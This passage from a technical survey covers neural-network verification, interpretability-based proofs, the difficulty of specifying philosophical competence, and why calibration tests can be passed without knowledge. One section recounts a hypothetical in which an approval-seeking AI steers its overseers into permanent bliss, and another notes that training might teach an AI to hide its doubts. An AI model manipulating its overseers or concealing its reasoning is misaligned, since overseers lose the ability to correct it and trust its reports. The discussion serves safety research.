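| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Levy and Perl write in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The results for VGG-16 show that this is no longer true in general. However, some of the 18 questions about that network allow only a single pixel to change, which makes a proof much easier than if all 150,528 input values could change.

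How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. Large language models are transformers, and the vision transformers in the table have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16. Their designers had reduced them to two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN answered only 123 of the 200 questions. That figure understates what verifiers can do with such networks, because the designers had also removed questions that a basic method could answer. Even so, the same kind of proof is far out of reach for models with billions of parameters.

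Many of the proofs also cover less than "every input" suggests. A typical property to prove is that an image classifier keeps the same label when each colour value in a given image changes by at most 1/255. This covers an enormous number of untested images, but to a person they all look like the original. If the original shows a dog, the proof doesn't cover a photograph of a different dog. Proofs about a network's whole range of operation exist mainly for networks with few input variables. One set of twelve problems concerns control systems with two to six input variables, whose safety conditions must hold in every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN solved all twelve, proving six of the properties and refuting six.

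Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they may have to accept more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. If each colour value may change by up to 2/255, one network labels 83.5% of the original pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of all the pictures there is a proof that the label stays correct under every allowed change. A network of the same design that has to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

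For large networks, computing bounds is easier than making them tight. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) ran interval, zonotope and related methods on networks with up to millions of neurons. But a bound that is quick to compute can still be too loose to be useful, like the bound of 2 in the small example.

Even the inputs to a language model are difficult to describe. A verifier for images can use a continuous range of colours, but texts are separate strings of tokens (words or parts of words). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so verification needs a set of texts with structure that a verifier can exploit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

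Researchers have therefore proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds on attention in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The bounds hold for small changes around a handful of sample texts. They can confirm that an observation about one input also holds for nearby inputs, but they don't limit what the model writes.

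*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a readable program in C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can compute. One C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets with four rules: count the opening brackets, count the closing ones, note whether the closing ones are ever ahead, and check that the totals match at the end. The researchers' tools learned such programs from examples and verified them, taking at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. The proofs about these programs don't carry over to a trained transformer, because existing translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers.

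Outsiders also face a practical obstacle because, as Levy and Perl note, a verifier requires the model's weights, and companies usually keep those of commercial models secret. The developer could run the verifier instead, but customers would then have to trust the developer's report.

### Mistakes by the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. These figures overstate the number of false proofs, since they include violations that a tool reported without a valid example. Agate's developer attributes its invalid examples to a last-minute bug.

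The figures can also include undetected false proofs. The right answer is usually unknown, so the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces an input that breaks the property. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been right, but the designers had removed questions for which they could find violations, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

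Verifiers often reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so an input close to the limit may break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The competition's organisers now run every reported violation with the same version of the same software. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but does not show whether the same violations would occur on other hardware.

Certificates would help here too. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to write out their proofs as a longer-term goal.

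### Proofs about confidence and error

So far, verifiers have mostly proved that outputs are stable or safe. A stable answer can be wrong, and a network that always outputs "90%" is perfectly stable. None of the competition problems that Ladner and colleagues describe requires calibration or abstention, though a few come close to properties of good reasoning:

- An object detector has to keep recognising an object, with confidence above a threshold, when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. It rules out a collapse in confidence but not unwarranted confidence.
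- Networks that help run databases and video streaming have to keep their prediction errors within limits, and some must give larger outputs for larger inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties.
- Sentence classifiers have to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, or questions in a medical dataset, however someone rephrases them.

The database networks are the best example of verified accuracy because the right answer is available independently. If a network predicts where a record is stored, for instance, the database contains the actual position. The same approach would work for a network that interprets a medical test, with Bayes' rule as the standard. A verifier could try to prove that, for any disease rate between 0.1% and 10%, the network's answer is never more than five percentage points above the correct posterior. Nobody has such a formula for interpreting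 a whole patient file.

A proof about the sentence classifiers can leave much uncovered. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies those numbers. The designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but some may be harmless because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate could also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

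An upper limit on a network's confidence is the kind of property a verifier can prove. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proved such limits in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They trained image classifiers to have low confidence on pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as a picture of a letter given to a classifier of digits. They then used interval bounds to prove that confidence stayed low on every image close to such a picture. If a system answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is below 50%, it is guaranteed to abstain throughout any region where confidence is provably below 50%. The proofs cover only neighbourhoods of particular pictures. They can't cover all images that are not digits, because nobody has defined that set.

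Calibration fits less neatly because no single output can violate it. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues therefore fix a set of labelled examples and bound how poor a classifier's calibration could become if an attacker slightly changed each one. They derive the bound directly for the Brier score and approximate it for a common measure of calibration error. The result covers only the chosen examples, so extending it to new patients also requires a statistical argument.

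### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers described so far don't require anyone to understand what a network's parts do. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer weights into an algorithm people can follow, might allow proofs that take less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on small transformers that output the largest number in a list.

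If the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no insight into how it works. According to the researchers, the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can use this explanation by examining the weights for each pair of numbers instead of each list. Finding how attention is divided between any two numbers takes 4,096 checks, and finding how strongly each number supports each answer takes another 4,096.

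Such a proof could work as follows, using invented figures. Suppose the checks establish that the largest number always receives at least 80% of the attention. Suppose also that full attention to it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead, and that full attention to any other number would put a wrong answer at most 20 points ahead. The right answer then wins by at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on every list.

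The shortcut gives a looser bound. For lists whose two largest numbers are close together, the guaranteed share of attention might be only 60%. The calculation then gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which does not prove that the answer is right. The model may answer all those lists correctly, but without a proof they count as errors in the proven lower bound on its accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee. The method can therefore grade explanations, which is useful because a plausible account of a network may leave out much of what the network does. The guarantee covers one trained network's average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs, so it doesn't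 certify any particular answer.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, shows that the gains can be modest. It examines networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

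Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying, even though their transformers had only one layer and lacked several standard components. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. If 100 deviations of up to 0.01 each have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1 or less. But a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign, which gives a total of up to 1.0. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the bound is useless.

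### Arguments weaker than proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about the typical case. This is the aim of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe arguments that produce an estimate and can be revised. One assumes that two quantities are independent until shown evidence of a connection, then updates the estimate.

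Suppose x₁ and x₂ are random in the small network at the start of this section. Each hidden unit is then positive half the time. If we presume the units are independent, we estimate that both are positive in 25% of cases. The estimate falls to 0 once we notice that one unit's total is always the negative of the other's. A valid proof would never need such a correction, but an argument that presumes independence can give a useful answer before anyone has found every such connection, and it can treat the 100 small deviations as mostly cancelling out.

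Making the idea rigorous requires a general rule for turning a set of arguments into an estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties such a rule should have and report that no existing candidate has all of them. It is particularly hard to accept good arguments without also accepting misleading ones. For example, a person could mention only the connections that lower an estimate of risk. Until there is a satisfactory rule, a heuristic argument provides neither certainty nor a proven probability of error.

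One possible use is to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will probably miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, compares two approaches on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output, which is more like a heuristic argument. Both did better than random sampling, but searching gave more accurate estimates.

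## The view that competence in open-ended reasoning cannot be specified in advance

Every proof about a network starts from a stated property, such as that an output stays below 1.5. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, argues that nobody can yet state such a property for some of the reasoning that matters most. Dai's main example is philosophy. How people would want a powerful AI to act depends on what is valuable, which beings can suffer and what makes a decision rational, and people have no agreed way to answer these questions.

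### What philosophy lacks

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice, shows the difficulty. A predictor that is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Those who favour taking both accept these averages but reply that the money is already in place, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

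The two sides can agree on every probability, so comparing their credences with an ideal would not show who is mistaken. A proof assistant could accept both arguments, because each is valid given its own premise about what makes a choice rational. An experiment would only confirm the averages. According to the blog Leiter Reports (2017), the philosopher David Chalmers holds more generally that argument doesn't compel philosophers to agree on big questions the way observation and experiment can compel scientists.

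Philosophy also has no formal theory of its own method. A commenter on the forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) contrasts it with mathematics, which logic and set theory formalise, and science, which Solomonoff induction formalises, though both imperfectly. Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them, with more weight on shorter programs. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes finding the same gap by repeatedly asking where a theory came from. Probability theory seemed to explain scientific method, and decision theory seemed to explain probability theory, but decision theory came from philosophers doing philosophy. Metaphilosophy is the study of what they are doing.

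Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to an endless game of debate, in which people keep proposing arguments and counterarguments while trying to judge them. The debate protocols described earlier stop when a human can judge what remains. In philosophy, an argument that has survived ten rounds of objections may fail in the eleventh, and people can also dispute the standard for judging it.

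### Metaphilosophical competence

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions. Metaphilosophical competence, strictly defined, is the ability to work out how such reasoning should go, for example well enough to teach it to a machine. In two 2018 forum posts, one author used the term more broadly, to describe someone who reaches true beliefs fairly quickly, appreciates how hard it is to avoid catastrophic mistakes, and prioritizes both. The author later agreed that this usage mixed general rationality with philosophical skill.

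One of the posts imagines a button that makes a chosen person a quadrillion times more powerful. That person might then fall into an "epistemic pit", a wrong conclusion that takes an enormous or even infinite time to abandon. The author tentatively guessed that fewer than 100 living people, or fewer than about 1 in 80 million, would be more likely than not to avoid an irreversible catastrophe. A commenter thought that more than 1% of people must be safe to empower, because more than 1% would let the world go on deliberating as it does now. The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about human nature, but nobody has a test for competence in open-ended reasoning that could narrow the gap.

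Another commenter asked how people could tell that they were in a pit, since they might also hold a conclusion forever because it is correct. The author hoped for a formal specification and saw logical induction as part of one. But the logical induction criterion concerns only long-run behaviour, so a logical inductor could spend any finite amount of time in a pit and still meet it.

### The 2018 exchange about manipulation

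The other post is about corrigible AI, which helps its operators notice and correct its mistakes and stay in control. It compares such an AI to a charismatic leader who sincerely wants to help, and whose followers willingly drink cyanide when the leader thinks it's a good idea. In the post's main story, an AI tries to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It ends hunger and disease and builds a virtual world, which people gradually move into. They approve of every step and eventually all choose permanent bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks about the suffering of wild animals. The AI agrees that people would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it before choosing bliss, but now they don't want to be disturbed.

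The only robust protection the author could imagine against manipulation by such a system was a formal guarantee that the AI is metaphilosophically competent. A commenter proposed other protections, such as limiting the AI's power, confining it to a narrow domain, or having it choose at random among good actions instead of looking for the best one. In response, the author restricted the claim to AI that is broadly more intelligent than people. With a weaker system, the outcome would depend mostly on the operator's competence. The author still found it hard to imagine an AI that was superhuman at engineering and understood people well, yet was no better than people at persuasion.

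Paul Christiano replied that one could tell the same story about a civilisation that never built AI but acquired other new technologies. He uses "alignment" in a narrower sense that excludes difficulties that would exist without AI. AI might make this difficulty worse by speeding up other kinds of progress more than deliberation, but Christiano thought that called for a separate solution. Another participant answered that an alignment method might also speed up some kinds of thinking more than others, and then the two problems would have to be solved together.

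Christiano's reply is about where the problem belongs and doesn't address how to specify competence. The author came close to a definition in the discussion, proposing that people might be competent enough if following a series of suggestions, each of which they would enthusiastically endorse, is actually good for them. This condition is clear and rules out the people in the story, but nobody can check it without knowing what is actually good for a person, which is one of the questions in dispute.

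### The argument in steps

The case against specification in advance can be set out as follows:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI will have to reason about philosophical questions, or will influence the people who do.
2. To specify competence in this reasoning, someone needs a standard that separates good reasoning from bad.
3. Nobody has such a standard, because philosophy has no agreed method, no feedback from experiments and no accepted account of what makes an argument good.
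4. So nobody can now specify this competence, and nobody can verify that a system has it.

The steps fit together. Most critics accept that philosophy lacks a formal standard but doubt that one is necessary. People may be able to recognise good reasoning without defining it, or to test a reasoner on questions with known answers and then trust it on the rest.

### Recognising good reasoning without a definition

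People can label pictures of dogs without being able to define a dog, and networks learn from the labels. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests a similar approach to philosophy in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. The essay's premise is that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. A reader can see, for example, that Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it. Human philosophers would therefore grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

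Dai doubts the premise, writing that people "often can't recognize good philosophy" and citing the popularity among professional philosophers of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This evidence will persuade only those who already think that taking both is a mistake. But the disagreement is itself a problem for the proposal. Graders of dog pictures rarely disagree sharply, whereas if half the graders of an argument for taking both boxes think it is excellent and half think it is confused, the AI can learn little from their grades about which reasoning to imitate.

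Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of grading its successor well, the chance that ten in a row would all do so is only about 60%. Nothing outside the process would reveal the failure. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several AIs separately and trusting them where they agree. Agreement is some evidence of truth, but Bentham's Bulldog also expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and systems that learned from the same books could share the same mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ideal follower of Kant might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case better reasoning would not make them agree.

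Even without a definition of good reasoning, graders can spot contradictions, misreadings of opponents and ignored objections, and a developer can train a model to avoid these faults. Graders have much less basis for judging between two careful arguments that reach opposite conclusions.

### Trusting a reasoner beyond the questions with known answers

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One constitution might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to the simplicity of theories. Developers would compare the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and then ask the best performer philosophical questions.

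This would eliminate many bad reasoners. But two constitutions could lead to identical forecasts and different answers to Newcomb's problem, since the disagreement there isn't about what will happen. The scores would then give no reason to prefer either one. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the two kinds of question may need different approaches, and that in ethics a reasoner may need the right intuitions to start with. One reader suggested also judging whether each constitution's norms are plausible in themselves. That seems sensible, but it relies on the human judgement about good reasoning that the plan was meant to replace.

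People know some things they can't check directly. One of the essay's examples is that stars still exist after they move beyond the visible universe. Another reader replied that this knowledge comes from a well-supported physical theory. The same theory covers the stars we can see and those we can't, so its success with visible stars is evidence that it holds for the others. Whether a trained network extends its reasoning in the same way is a separate empirical question.

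According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science that advances through many small contributions and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, an AI that could automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. Dai, by contrast, is suspicious of any claim that the same AI methods work equally well for both, because the methods humans use look so different. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

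General intelligence gave people some philosophical ability even though evolution didn't select them for correct views on Newcomb's problem, and the same might happen with AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it likely that AIs would at least get closer than humans. Even if this prediction about capability is correct, people would still need a way to tell whether a particular AI had that capability.

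### No specification exists, none is known, or none is needed

Sceptics about specification can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The most radical claim is that no specification exists. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Connor Leahy found it plausible that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility". Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, takes a related position on ethics in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend our existing moral practices to such a case, yet people may still care that an AI extends them in a human way. If so, a specification could still exist for a particular person or group, and nobody has shown that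 this is impossible. It would probably be complicated, and different people might need different ones.

The claim that no such specification is known is much easier to defend. None of the proposals above supplies one, and Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, estimates from the history of comparable fields that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. Dai also sets a high standard for a solution, which would have to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Sorting has a specification that everyone accepts, but a less complete theory of good reasoning could still be useful. One reply to Dai suggested improving such a theory in stages, using each version to develop the next, much as programmers use an early compiler to build a better one. This could work without a perfect starting point, but there is no guarantee that it would correct a bad one.

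Carlsmith argues that, for now, no such specification is needed. People have always had to take the next few steps without knowing the whole path, and they can leave many philosophical questions until they have AI systems to help with them. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to classify an AI's most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about its motives, as bad. David Dalrymple, whose earlier work proposed quantitative guarantees for AI, now seems to favour a similar division of labour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that Dalrymple still wants to contain unsafe AI and use only outputs that come with proofs, such as verified software. But Dalrymple has also made the AI's own wisdom a goal, and there is no comparable formal test for wisdom.

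In December 2025, Dai raised a problem with training an AI to be both obedient and wise. Nobody knows whether there is an objective morality that could conflict with human wishes. A competent reasoner should therefore be unsure that serving people is always right, but alignment training may reward it for being sure. The training could then produce unwarranted confidence or teach the AI to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested having one system research philosophy while others follow instructions. This might remove the pressure on the research system, but someone would still have to decide which of its conclusions to act on.

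Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. People can't wait for advanced AI to help them decide what counts as manipulation, because an AI that is helping them may already be able to manipulate them. Dai writes that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. Carlsmith is more hopeful that developers can train AIs to apply the concept of manipulation as people would, without a full theory. A developer could specify part of the concept, for example by forbidding false statements and threats, but the AI in the 2018 story needs neither. It answers the philosopher's questions openly, and everyone had approved of what it did.

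## Whether a test of good judgement can be passed without knowledge

A specification of part of good reasoning may be too easy to meet. Suppose rain and sun alternate daily, and a forecaster who hasn't noticed the pattern gives a 50% chance of rain every day. It rains on half the days, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Epistemic caution, LawZero's standard for avoiding unwarranted confidence, has the same weakness, since a predictor that always outputs 50% meets it perfectly.

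Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, require a test of forecasters to be complete, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will probably pass, and sound, meaning that an uninformed forecaster probably won't. As tests, calibration and caution are complete but not sound. For a large class of tests, designing a harder one cannot solve this problem.

### What calibration is worth

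Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, measure calibration with a score. For each forecast value, such as 70%, they take the gap between that value and the share of those days on which it rained. They square the gaps and average them, weighting each by how often the forecaster used that value. Here is how three forecasters do when dry and rainy days alternate:

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average Brier penalty |
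|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% on dry days, 100% on rainy days | 0 | 0 |
| 10% on dry days, 90% on rainy days | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The calibration score ranks the forecaster who noticed nothing above the one who says 10% and 90%, although the latter is far more informative.

Calibration is still useful. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes, someone who trusts them receives the total benefit they expected. Suppose a person loses 1 unit of benefit on each day they carry an umbrella and 3 units on each day they get wet. Someone who trusts the 50% forecasts expects to lose 1.5 units a day without an umbrella, so they carry one every day and lose 100 units in 100 days, as they expected. Someone who knows which days will be rainy carries an umbrella only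 on those 50 days and loses half as much.

### How an ignorant forecaster becomes calibrated

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated in the long run. If someone's credence in rain is 70% on each of many days, the laws of probability require them to expect rain on about 70% of those days. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) explains that, as a result, a true expert never fails the calibration test.

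Ignorant forecasters seemed less able to pass. Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster, meaning one who follows a fixed rule without randomness, is calibrated on every possible sequence. Any such rule fails if it rains whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The frequency of rain is then 100% after forecasts below 50% and 0% after all others, so each forecast value is at least 50 percentage points from the frequency it should match.

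In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomising removes this obstacle. A forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be almost certain of becoming calibrated, whatever the weather does. Their 2011 survey proves a slightly weaker version by treating the problem as a game against Nature:

1. Fix the number of days. Each day the forecaster chooses one of the values 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k*, …, 1, and Nature chooses rain or sun. At the end, the forecaster loses an amount equal to the calibration score.
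2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, the expected score would be at most 1/*k*.
3. In a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, moving second brings no advantage if both sides can randomise. This is the minimax theorem. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps the expected score to at most 1/*k* without any announcement.

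Oakes's construction fails here because Nature would have to know today's random choice before setting today's weather. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If the forecaster uses whole percentages, *k* is 100 and the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. This proof needs *k* to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of days, so a *k* of 100 would require far more than a million daily forecasts.

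The minimax theorem does not give the strategy, but for weaker tests the strategy can be very simple. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Bob, who knows nothing, announces 100% if his forecasts have been too low on average so far, 0% if they have been too high, and 50% if they have been exactly right. Whatever happens next, his average error shrinks towards zero.

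*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods of this kind, which make each prediction by correcting past mistakes. In its simplest example, the forecaster announces a 0% chance of rain on the first day, and after that announces 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. Counting 100% as 1, the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most 1, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the true frequency of rain. If dry and rainy days alternate, this forecaster is completely confident and wrong every day after the first, but still passes the test.

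### Why a harder test does not help

Alvaro Sandroni generalised the result in 2003 to every test that meets two conditions:

- It gives its verdict after a fixed number of days.
- It passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are.

For every such test, a forecaster with no knowledge has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same kind of game, with the payoff depending on whether the forecaster passes. If Nature announced its probabilities, the forecaster could repeat them and would probably pass, by the second condition.

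A test that lasts one day shows the difficulty. Suppose ε is 5%, and a forecaster says 30% before a rainy day. The test can't fail this forecaster, because it would then fail someone who correctly said 30% with a probability of 30%, which is more than ε. It can fail only people who gave less than 5% to what happened, so a forecaster who says 50% passes whatever the weather. A longer test can be more discriminating, but Sandroni's theorem shows that there is always a strategy for passing it without knowledge.

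The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests. Foster and Vohra note that such a mixture still meets the theorem's conditions.

Olszewski and Sandroni remove the deadline, so the tester can collect data forever. Their result covers future-independent tests, which depend only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. Such a test can't reject Bob today for believing that if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes the test with probability 1 − ε, Bob can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes.

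Tests that do use such conditional predictions can avoid the problem. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant strategy can reliably pass. The forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. A trained network can meet that requirement more easily than a human forecaster, because anyone who has the network can run it on histories that never happened. But the construction uses the axiom of choice, an assumption in set theory that can prove something exists without giving a way to compute it. Foster and Vohra report that a related test can take extremely long to fail an ignorant forecaster.

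All these ignorant strategies also depend on feedback, because each forecast responds to earlier outcomes. Suppose a hospital asks a network with fixed weights for the probability that each of 1,000 patients is ill, and reveals the diagnoses only afterwards. The network can't correct its errors as it goes, so the theorems above don't show that a network without knowledge could pass this test. If 300 patients are ill, always answering 50% would fail, but always answering 30% would pass, as in the earlier clinic example.

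### Harder computations, rivals and scores

Lance Fortnow and Vohra keep Sandroni's conditions but limit the forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006), the test treats the record of rain and sun as binary digits that may spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,051, 97 and 83. It fails a forecaster only if the correct factors appear after the forecaster gave them a probability below ε. This rarely happens to someone who knows the true probabilities, since events that unlikely rarely occur. An ignorant forecaster must be able to pass even if the correct factors always follow, so it has to give them a probability of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then find the factors by drawing about 1/ε samples from the forecasts. With limited computing power, this would be a fast method for factoring large numbers, which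 Fortnow and Vohra consider unlikely to exist. They also give a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving problems thought to be even harder.

These tests are sound against forecasters with realistic computers, but they detect skill at factoring rather than knowledge of the weather. Limiting computing power doesn't stop ignorant forecasters from passing ordinary calibration tests either. According to *Expressible inspections* (2013), for every calibration test, some ignorant strategy passes and runs in polynomial time.

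Another option is to test several forecasters together. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test requires each expert to be calibrated on each set of days that share the same combination of forecasts. If Ann always forecasts a 50% chance of rain and Ben correctly alternates between 0% and 100%, Ann fails because it rains on all the days when she says 50% and he says 100%. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports that an expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. It also describes a different way to compare two experts, only one of whom is informed. This method either identifies the informed expert or finds that their forecasts are close together, in which case choosing the wrong expert does little harm.

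A test that compares experts works only if at least one of them is informed. Foster and Vohra cite a later result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that when no expert knows the truth, each can still produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify one who does. Comparing several medical models would not reveal a blind spot they all share.

Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, also distinguish the forecasters in the table above. Always saying 50% earns a penalty of 0.25 a day, while saying 10% and 90% earns 0.01. Unlike calibration tests, these rules discourage experts from concealing what they know. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who benefits from a listener's decisions. Truthful forecasts pass the listener's calibration test, but so may other forecasts that benefit the expert more. For example, an umbrella seller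 who knows that rain and sun alternate could forecast a 50% chance of rain every day, stay calibrated, and sell umbrellas on sunny days too.

But a score has no fixed pass mark. An average penalty of 0.25 is terrible when the weather alternates, but the best anyone can expect when a fair coin decides it. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has the same problem, because its best possible long-run value is the entropy of the weather, a measure of how unpredictable it is, which a tester would need to know in advance. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate a forecaster when the underlying process is unknown. In medicine, a score could show that one model predicts better than another, but not that either predicts as well as the patients' files allow.

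### Calibration on many groups at once

The always-50% forecaster looks good only because the calibration test averages over all days. Dividing the days into groups can expose the ignorance, as these two weather patterns show:

| Group of days | Forecast | Rain if the pattern is dry, rain | Rain if the pattern is dry, dry, rain, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Odd-numbered days | 50% | 0% | 50% |
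| Even-numbered days | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Days after two dry days | 50% | No such days | 100% |

When the weather alternates daily, a tester can expose the forecaster by checking the odd-numbered days. That check doesn't work on the slower pattern that Foster and Vohra use to show that checking a few groups of days may not be enough. For that pattern, the tester has to check the days that follow two dry days.

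Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call the general requirement multicalibration. A predictor must be calibrated, to within an error α, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection could include every group that a small decision tree can pick out from a patient's data. In the earlier example of two doctors, one gave all 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 were. That doctor is calibrated overall but not on the ten patients with clear scans, of whom only three were ill.

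To train such a predictor, an algorithm repeatedly finds a group where the predictions are too high or too low and adjusts them, until no large error remains. In the simplest analysis, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Greater precision increases it more, since halving α multiplies the bound by 64. Smaller groups also require more examples. Calibration on every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide.

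The method also can't protect groups that nobody included. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes looking for groups that the model has implicitly learned to distinguish.

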